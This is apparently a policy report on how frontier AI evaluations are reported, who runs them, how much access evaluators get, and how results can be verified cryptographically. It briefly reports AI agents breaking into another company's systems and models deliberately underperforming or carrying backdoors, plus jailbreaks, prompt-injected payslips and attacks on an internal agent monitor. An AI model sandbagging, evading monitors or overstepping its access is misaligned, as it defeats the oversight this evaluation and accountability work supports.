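Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts SB 53's public reports with similar duties under the EU's AI Act, which require disclosure directly to regulators. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Maheshwari and colleagues find that the Code, like both state laws, requires reports on the risks of internal use, and they propose a common format for all three.

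Neither state law requires anything close to the detail in STREAM. A developer could probably "summarise" its results in one sentence saying that the model stayed below the company's threshold for biological weapons. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch", and Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that it provides only "disclosure of intentions". Stanford's description is a little harsh, because developers must also summarise their results and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check the results.

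New York's Department of Financial Services could perhaps require more by defining what a summary must contain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the department has broad power to make rules.

The reporting duties in the two state laws would not help the bank, since fraud with doctored payslips is far from a catastrophic risk. The bank would have to ask for the test details in its contract with the vendor.

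### Canada's advice to evaluators

The bank could base its request on Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the international network of AI institutes that applies to evaluations of any kind. At a minimum, evaluators should explain the test's purpose, the uses it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, and the limits of the results. They should also disclose conflicts of interest, for which STREAM has no separate criterion. In the loan example, the vendor would have to say that it tested its own product.

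Evaluators should describe the user they assumed, such as an ordinary customer who asks once or a criminal who rephrases the same request hundreds of times. They should also state when they wrote the questions, because an old answer key could make an up-to-date model look wrong. The guide's example is the question "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?"

The guide recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95 per cent interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent. A second model with 87 correct answers may be no better, because the estimated difference of 4 points has an interval from about −6 to 14, which includes zero. The two models' individual intervals also overlap, but this is a rougher test, since intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant.

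### The case against disclosure

A detailed account of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards could help others do the same, and a high score could attract criminals to the model. STREAM therefore does not penalise developers for withholding dangerous details if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada also recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted organisations and the system's developer. Both state laws let companies redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

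This answers the objection for most of STREAM, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing how many questions the evaluation had or what the experts earned. It works less well for elicitation, where the details outsiders most need may also be the most sensitive. In those cases, the public has to rely on the independent body's judgment.

Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, since later models may train on them. But STREAM asks for only one example. Anthropic could publish one question from the private test of 33 biological weapons questions and leave it out of future scores. Publishing a whole test is much riskier. The Canadian guide warns that developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators need to keep a large share private. Comparing scores on the public and private questions can then reveal contamination. If a model scores 90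 per cent on the public questions and 70 per cent on equally difficult private ones, it has probably trained on the public questions or close copies.

The objection that reporting standards reward form-filling is harder to answer. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. They also had five people score two reports to check whether their scores agreed, then clarified the criteria. But a STREAM score measures only the quality of the reporting. A developer could get full marks for an honest and thorough description of a bad test, so STREAM's designers say that nobody should use the score to judge whether a model is safe. Such a report would still be useful, because readers could see what was wrong with the test.

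A bigger problem is that a developer can earn full credit on disagreements with a stock answer, stating that there were none and explaining how it would have handled them. It could copy that paragraph from one report to the next, and outsiders would have no way to check it. SB 53 offers some protection because a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk could lead to a fine, but someone inside the company would probably have to report it. Figures such as the number of questions or the experts' scores are easier to check, at least when the benchmark is public.

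*EvalCards* (2025), which proposes another reporting format, recommends studying how much work reports take and how well readers understand them. Researchers could also plant a flaw in a report, such as an unsuitable answer format, and count how many readers notice it.

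## Who should carry out evaluations, and how much access do they need?

Even with a complete report on the 299 doctored payslips, the bank has to trust that the vendor ran the test as described. Someone else could repeat the test, but they would need the right skills, access to the agent and the freedom to publish an unwelcome result.

### Four candidates

| Evaluator | Independence | Expertise | Access | Power to publish |
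|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Weak, because a bad result can delay its own product | Knows the system best, but may lack specialists in areas such as biosecurity | Complete | Complete, including the power to leave things out |
| A hired evaluator | Depends on how much it needs the developer's money and goodwill | Often specialised | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the contract allows |
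| A government institute | Financially independent of developers, but open to political pressure | Strong on national security, but hard to build up at scale | Sometimes deeper than private evaluators get, but usually voluntary | Wide in principle, seldom used in full |
| An unpaid outside researcher | Financially independent | Varies | Usually the public product | Free to publish, but may lose access or face legal threats |

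The developer can test throughout training and has to find most of the problems itself, but Brundage and colleagues still see good reasons for outside scrutiny. Safety teams may be pressured to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date, and close-knit teams can dismiss their own doubts. A specialist may also know a test better than the developer. For instance, SecureBio's retest of OpenAI's o3 showed an improvement in virology that OpenAI's own scores had hidden.

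Government institutes have found problems that developers then fixed before release. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. Governments may also have a political interest in the result, as the commerce secretary's remarks on CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation suggest. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, partly so that no single institution controls the scrutiny of AI.

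Unpaid researchers can look for problems that nobody thought to include in a contract. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that they risk losing access or facing legal threats, and may not know whom to warn. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) that people who test ordinary software for weaknesses have rules for reporting them, while AI researchers do not. Flaws in a model's interface are particularly awkward to report because they can affect every company that builds on the model.

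For the loan agent, the vendor should run the payslip test before every release, and an evaluator chosen by the bank should repeat it with payslips the vendor has never seen. Many uses of AI would not justify the expense. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a model needs an independent evaluator depends on what people use it for. The same model might need one when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

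### Grades of access

The bank's evaluator can learn a lot just by submitting payslips, but an evaluator judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon may need to examine the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades access by how much of a model an evaluator can see and change.

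| Grade | What the evaluator can do | Errors it reduces | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the public product | Few, since safeguards may hide what the model can do and any warning comes too late | Very little |
| Black-box | Submit prompts to the unreleased model, switch off its filters, try versions without safety training and read its reasoning | Mistaking a refusal for inability | Little about the design, but a dishonest evaluator could misuse an unguarded version |
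| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next token, and train the model further on chosen data | Imprecise estimates, and abilities that ordinary prompts miss | The model's size and architecture, and ways to remove its safeguards |
| White-box | Also see and change all its internal workings | Hidden behaviour that none of the prompts triggers, including deliberate underperformance | Enough to reverse-engineer parts of the model, possibly even its weights |

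The probabilities available with grey-box access can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only submit prompts would need 29,956 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, by the same calculation as for the payslips. An evaluator with grey-box access can multiply together the probabilities of each successive token in that answer to get the figure of 1 in 10,000 directly. This works best for short answers whose wording the evaluator can specify in advance. If the model reasons at length before answering, the probability also depends on the reasoning.

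Evaluators also need information and time. If they know the developer's standing instructions to the model, they can tell whether it was unable to answer a question or was instructed not to. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. Longer access also makes them less likely to overstate a danger.

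More of one kind of access does not fully make up for a lack of another. For example, a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find by prompting alone, even for someone who has the whole training dataset.

Developers can limit leaks by keeping the weights on their own servers and having evaluators work through a controlled interface or on site. Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards already make grey-box access practical. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a model with secret weights.

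A supplier can also block the evaluation of a system that is already in use. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its algorithmic system. The agency failed to give state auditors credible, complete and timely data, which delayed later audits. The bank should therefore write its evaluator's access into the contract with the vendor.

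### Four levels of assurance

People who rely on an audit need to know how much the auditor accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI developers.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, and a few internal documents about one system | Most of what the company says, including that it follows its written policies | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
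| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, decision records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to every model, continuous monitoring, and any process or relevant member of staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
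| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records throughout, the hardware itself, and sites inspected without warning | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

A level describes confidence in the finding, so an AAL-3 audit could establish very firmly that a company's safeguards are poor.

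In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, though they describe these figures as very uncertain.

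AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. One obstacle is that the auditor has to be confident that the company has left out nothing important, which is difficult when an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The paper suggests that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Two inspections in 2026 gave evaluators more access to companies than earlier evaluations had. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes them as the first "embedded assessments", in which evaluators get access similar to an employee's. In March, one person from METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI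 investigating agents that had broken into another company's systems. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Both inspections were too short and narrow to count as AAL-2, which takes months and covers the company's practices more broadly.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues want these to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They would let developers remove sensitive information from the reports, but not findings that merely look bad. Kalkar and colleagues are warier. They point out that developers still largely set the terms, and that evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same circles and think alike about AI risk. Working on site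 probably makes both problems worse, although it also gives evaluators evidence they could not get any other way.

### Whole companies and expiry dates

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still be wrong about the company that made it, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They describe several ways this can happen. The auditor may examine the flagship product but not a riskier internal model, or the developer may relax a filter after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of steps. A company may also protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, and a thief who steals them could run the model without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

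Kalkar and colleagues seem to want the opposite. They would limit each finding to a defined service, version and use, and never apply it to a developer or brand in general. The two papers address different needs. The bank wants to know whether its loan agent, with the permissions it has, resists doctored payslips. Even a good audit of the model's developer would not settle that. A government worried about stolen weights needs to know about the developer. The bank would still benefit from an audit of the developer, because the bank's own evaluator cannot see how the developer trained the model or protects it.

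Both papers recommend that findings lapse when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of them changed materially, the auditor would suspend or downgrade the conclusion until someone had reviewed it. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happened, and monitor the live service automatically.

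There is no consensus on how large a change has to be to count as material. If small changes count, a frequently updated system might be under review most of the time, and buyers would learn to ignore the warning.

### AEF-1 and SecureBio

Evaluators have begun to set minimum terms for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founders include METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, launched in December 2025 with a standard called AEF-1. Under AEF-1, evaluators need enough access to answer their question, and they choose their own methods. Their pay must not depend on the results, and they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. People should not take part in evaluating a company if they or an immediate relative directly own shares in it.

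SecureBio has published an account of how it applies the standard. SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model close to the one they will release, and one without safety filters. Its reports state which versions it tested and whether its access was insufficient. It asks some companies to cover its costs, accepts no money for other assessments, and discloses which arrangement applied. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. SecureBio tells readers whether anything it removed affects the conclusions.

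Some of SecureBio's practices go beyond AEF-1. It keeps a set of tasks that it shares with no one, and checks for contamination by comparing models' scores on these tasks with their scores on its other tasks. It gives developers only summary scores, so they cannot tune a model to particular questions.

SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when it considers disclosure appropriate, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the developer's version leaves out a caveat, readers can find it in SecureBio's.

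However, SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and is describing its own compliance. Brundage and colleagues suggest funding independent watchdogs to check whether assessments meet the standard.

### When the audited company pays

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and many risky mortgage securities ended up with top ratings. Kalkar and colleagues see the same danger in AI, where developers choose and pay their evaluators. AEF-1's rule on pay does not remove this danger, because an evaluator may still want the next contract.

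Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many evaluators are small and can easily become dependent on a developer. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees is a common warning sign. An AI auditor that earned the same from every client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 per cent and eleven to stay below 10. That is difficult with so few leading developers, unless the auditor also works for other kinds of company. Even an evaluator that takes no money may worry that it will lose access to the next model if its report is harsh.

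Insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues list these options but do not choose between them because there is little evidence on how well each works. Insurers are promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The bank could also pay for its own evaluation. It has a strong interest in avoiding fraud, but if it has already announced a launch date, it may also be hoping for a pass.

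Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that developers would have to pay into, with an independent administrator who assigns and pays the evaluators. Voluntary funding can leave an overseer dependent on the company it oversees. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' content, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. The proposed fund would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, but the administrator would have to know enough about evaluation to pick a good one.

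Accreditation could help with that choice. Brundage and colleagues want tiered certificates with specialisms such as biosecurity. Kalkar and colleagues would test evaluators the way forensic laboratories test their staff, sometimes by hiding practice cases among the real ones. Both groups also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. It would inspect audits, and evaluators who did poor work could lose their accreditation.

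US states have so far adopted different parts of this system. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets the state designate independent evaluators but does not require any developer to use one. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, but does not name a body to decide which auditors are qualified.

Unpaid researchers need legal protection more than accreditation. A safe harbour would shield them from lawsuits and account suspensions as long as they acted in good faith, disclosed flaws responsibly and did not misuse what they found. Developers could promise much of this without waiting for a law. Paid auditors might refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of being sued, so Brundage and colleagues would extend some protection to them too. But they warn against protection so broad that neither the auditor nor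 the developer is liable when an audited system causes harm.

### "Where appropriate"

Developers want to keep more discretion. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, supports third-party assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to internal work. An outsider might confirm the developer's tests by repeating them or reviewing the reasoning, or might test the model with different methods. The Forum also counts supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks as third-party assessment. This last kind is more a help to the developer than a check on its work. A company could hire a biologist to design a test and truthfully report third-party involvement, even if nobody outside the company had examined the results.

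The forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary. It has some good arguments for caution, since qualified assessors are scarce, and repeating a large set of tests takes time and computing power and may expose trade secrets. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose the opposite default, in which evaluators get what they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. Their approach is better for finding unexpected problems, because a developer cannot know in advance what information such a search will need.

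Giving developers discretion over methods is sensible, since a minor update needs less scrutiny than a new model. Letting them decide whether to invite outside evaluators is harder to defend, because they have the strongest reason to avoid an assessment when they expect a bad result. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Kalkar and colleagues accept that many systems do not need an independent assessment, but they want lawmakers to set the criteria for requiring one, including how severe and reversible the harm could be and whether people can contest the system's decisions. An AI loan agent that refuses applicants within a minute could well meet those criteria, even if its vendor thought an outside assessment unnecessary.

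## How can results be checked when the tests or the model must stay secret?

An evaluator working inside an AI company can reach a sound conclusion and still be unable to show anyone else the evidence for it. Publishing the test questions might help an attacker or spoil the test, and the model is usually a trade secret. The US government's review of advanced AI models is currently the hardest case to check, because outsiders cannot see the tests, the unreleased models or the rules of the review.

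### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models have reached that threshold after consulting other officials.

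The order also calls for a voluntary framework. Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government together select these organisations, which receive the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

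The agencies had 60 days. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would see it.

Outsiders know of its contents only from unnamed people who attended or heard about the briefings. According to their accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and leaves out open models. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. The government would therefore have an audit trail of its own access, but nobody outside the process could check it.

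### A shutdown in June

While the agencies were still writing the framework, the government used a separate power, export control, to take two models off the market. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a directive it received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

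According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. The company then trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day.

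If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon report revealed a gap in the safeguards but no new danger. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is right, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in that answer and the government did not publish its evidence or the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department has often done so for chip sales to China, but never on this scale. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls the legal authority plausible and the facts murky.

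Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of partners until July. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, although none of them does alone. In his view, companies can hardly treat the review as voluntary after watching the government shut down a competitor's product. Conner (2026) also described the steps as licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare.

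Conner says the shutdown starkly contradicts the order's clause on licensing. Legally, it may not, because the clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and Commerce probably acted under a different law. His practical argument is stronger, though it rests on two cases from a single month. A developer with a powerful new model now has good reason to get the government's agreement before releasing it. Under an ordinary licensing law, the developer would at least know what standard to meet, how long a decision could take and where to appeal.

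### The government's reasons

The order does not explain why the benchmark has to be classified. Two possible reasons are that detailed tests of hacking ability could help hackers, and that developers who knew the threshold could train their models to score below it.

The government had to justify withholding the other documents after a non-profit group sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the lawsuit, filed on 1 September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's reply of 30 October, which refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found:

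| Records | Pages | Reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and protection of internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Protection of internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

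The case for withholding the partners' names is fairly good. The government says it derived them from companies' confidential customer lists, and publishing them would also show attackers whose accounts to steal. The case for keeping an entire seven-page description of a procedure secret seems weaker. In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The national security exemption applies only to classified information, so either that report was wrong or officials later classified at least part of the framework. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

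The public may also be getting fewer test results. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an instruction to a testing body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing reports on leading models. In July, CAISI still published its assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with UK AISI, so any such instruction did not cover every model.

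### Outside assessors and partial disclosure

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first, with federal agencies still making the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their long-term government contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

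The centres could catch technical mistakes, but they would be less useful against political pressure because they depend on the government whose decisions they would be checking. The proposal would also have NIST publish the qualifications for trusted partners, based on what the organisations do. This would help more against political pressure, because a hospital or a power company could tell whether it was eligible and object if the government left it out.

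The government could make much of the review public without revealing any tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the US government has for decades published thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. She proposes that it publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, and yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. If the 30 days for review ran out, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power.

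A redacted report on one model might state that the review lasted 24 days, name the law the agency relied on, and say that the agency allowed release on condition that the developer strengthened a filter. The agency would black out the attack that made the stronger filter necessary. Readers could not judge whether the condition was justified, but they could compare reports to see whether reviews of one company's models regularly took longer than reviews of another's.

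Legislators on the relevant committees could read the classified findings in private and ask why two similar models received different treatment. De Mooy also wants an unclassified summary for Congress, and a duty to notify Congress or an inspector general if the reviewers fail to report. Such oversight would work only if the committees had technical staff and wanted to challenge the administration. Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework, so there is some political demand for scrutiny.

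The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, drew on expert discussions to set out preliminary tiers for sharing the results of biological safety tests in its *Issue Brief*. A similar scheme could work for cyber tests.

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, main findings, limitations and results on public benchmarks |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and techniques used to bring out a model's abilities |
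| 3 | Those responsible for managing the risk, such as the developer | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

Several items can move to a more restricted tier if the result is alarming. That is reasonable for a working attack, but if developers publish reassuring results in detail and hold back worrying ones, readers will get too favourable an impression of AI models in general. Developers could reduce this bias by promising before each test to publish at least an overall risk level, whatever the result. The brief suggests publishing such a level even when a model crosses a danger threshold, but doesn't require it.

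### Fixing a test in advance

Under all these arrangements, the public still has to trust somebody who has seen the secret test or model. Cryptography can remove the need for that trust on some narrow points, such as whether an evaluator changed the test after seeing the results.

Suppose the bank's evaluator wants to keep its 299 doctored payslips secret, and the vendor of the loan agent suspects that the evaluator will swap in harder ones if the agent does well. The evaluator can use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and for a modern function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The procedure has four steps:

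1. The evaluator puts the payslips, scoring rules and pass mark into a file *T* and generates a long random number *r*.
2. It calculates *c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *T*), where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two together. It publishes *c* before the test.
3. It runs the test and reports the score.
4. Later, it releases *r* and *T*. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the answer is *c*.

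The random number prevents guessing. If the evaluator hashed a pass mark alone, and the vendor knew it was a whole percentage from 1 to 100, the vendor could hash all 100 possibilities and see which one matched.

This takes little computation, since a laptop can hash a gigabyte in seconds. It proves that the file existed when the evaluator published *c* and has not changed since. It cannot show that the payslips are realistic, that the evaluator used them or that nobody leaked them to the vendor. A dishonest evaluator could also publish hashes of several test sets and reveal only the set that gave the result it wanted. To prevent this, each evaluation needs a single hash in a public register.

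Releasing the whole file would spoil the test for future use. The evaluator can instead hash each payslip separately, with its own random number, publish the hashes, and reveal only a sample. An outsider must choose the sample at random after the hashes are public. If a tenth of the payslips were faulty, a sample of 29 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty payslip. The evaluator then has to replace those 29 before the next test.

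The NSA could publish a hash of its classified benchmark and threshold without revealing anything about them. A congressional committee with access to the file could later check that the agency had held two competing companies to the same threshold. Conner fears that a president could block one company's model and approve a rival's. This check would make such favoritism much easier to detect if it involved using different thresholds.

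### Running a secret test on a secret model

A hash does not help if the vendor refuses to hand over its model and the evaluator refuses to hand over its payslips. They can instead use a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Its chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program is running. An evaluation would go as follows:

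1. The vendor and the evaluator agree on a testing program, inspect its code and calculate its hash.
2. The computer loads the program into the protected area. The chip calculates the hash of what it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. Both sides check the signature and the hash. The vendor then sends the model and the evaluator sends the payslips, each encrypted so that only the protected program can read them.
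4. The program runs the test. It releases the score, together with hashes of the model and the test set, in a signed statement, and then deletes its inputs.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of this kind in *Attestable Audits* and ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. The added computing time is modest. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found that language models ran 4–8 per cent slower in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 8 per cent, a test that normally takes 100 hours would take about 109.

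The signed statement shows that a particular program ran a particular test on a particular model and obtained the reported score. This holds only if the hardware is secure, and people with physical access may be able to compromise it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) used equipment costing less than $1,000 to spy on a server's memory and extract the keys that sign such statements. A vendor that did this on its own premises could forge a perfect score, so the computer should be somewhere that neither side controls.

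If the program releases only a score, neither the evaluator nor anyone else can check the transcripts for formatting errors. If it releases full transcripts, the vendor may learn the questions or the evaluator may learn about the model. The vendor and the evaluator could agree to let a cleared third person read a sample of the transcripts.

Attested testing might suit the government's review too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would create a target for attackers. An agency that ran its benchmark in protected hardware would not need its own readable copy of each model.

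### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues used such proofs to show that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated score. The developer first publishes a commitment *C* to the weights *W*, much as the evaluator did with its payslips. After running the test *T*, it proves that it knows a *W* and a random number *r* for which

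*H*(*r* ‖ *W*) = *C* and Score(*W*, *T*) = *s*

Here *s* is the score the developer announced. To produce the proof, the developer writes the model's calculations as a very large set of equations and shows that its secret values satisfy them all. The equations generally use whole numbers, so the proof applies to a rounded version of the model, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

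The person checking the proof does not have to repeat all the computation. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. To check a claim that *A* × *B* = *D*, one can pick a random column of numbers *v* and test whether *A*(*Bv*) = *Dv*. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million. If each number in *v* is picked at random from 2⁶⁴ possible values, a false claim would pass less than once in 10¹⁹ checks. Zero-knowledge systems use related random checks on values that stay hidden.

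Producing the proof is the slow part. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved one run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported taking up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which a graphics chip can normally complete in less than a second. At that speed, proofs for 299 payslips would take about three days. If the loan agent ran its model ten times for each application, the proofs would take about a month. Newer systems may well be faster, but leading models are also much larger.

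Unlike an attestation, the proof does not depend on a chip manufacturer. But the developer runs the test and so must have it, which means the method can protect a secret model, not a secret benchmark. Requiring the developer to publish its commitment before it receives the questions partly makes up for this, because it then cannot tune the model to them. It will still know the questions next time.

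Proofs and attestations do not show whether the test was good. If the hidden instructions in the payslips are clumsy, both methods will confirm a perfect score that means very little. Somebody has to read the test and judge its quality, and for a classified benchmark that person needs a security clearance. This is a good argument for involving the federal research centres.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

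The vendor could pass the payslip test with one agent and supply the bank with a cheaper one. To rule this out, the hash in the test result must match that of the system the bank's customers use.

The hash has to cover more than the model's weights. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a hash of the weights alone would not distinguish the public version from the one reserved for selected partners. For the loan agent, the hash should cover the model, its instructions, the document reader, the filters, the agent's permissions and the lending rules.

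If the vendor runs the agent in attested hardware, the bank can request a signed statement of that combined hash at any time and compare it with the evaluation report. Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow to accompany every loan decision, but the bank could use them for spot checks. The vendor would commit to each answer when giving it, and the bank would later choose some at random for the vendor to prove. If the vendor had used a different model for 5 per cent of its answers, a sample of 59 would expose it about 95 per cent of the time. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take about 15 hours.

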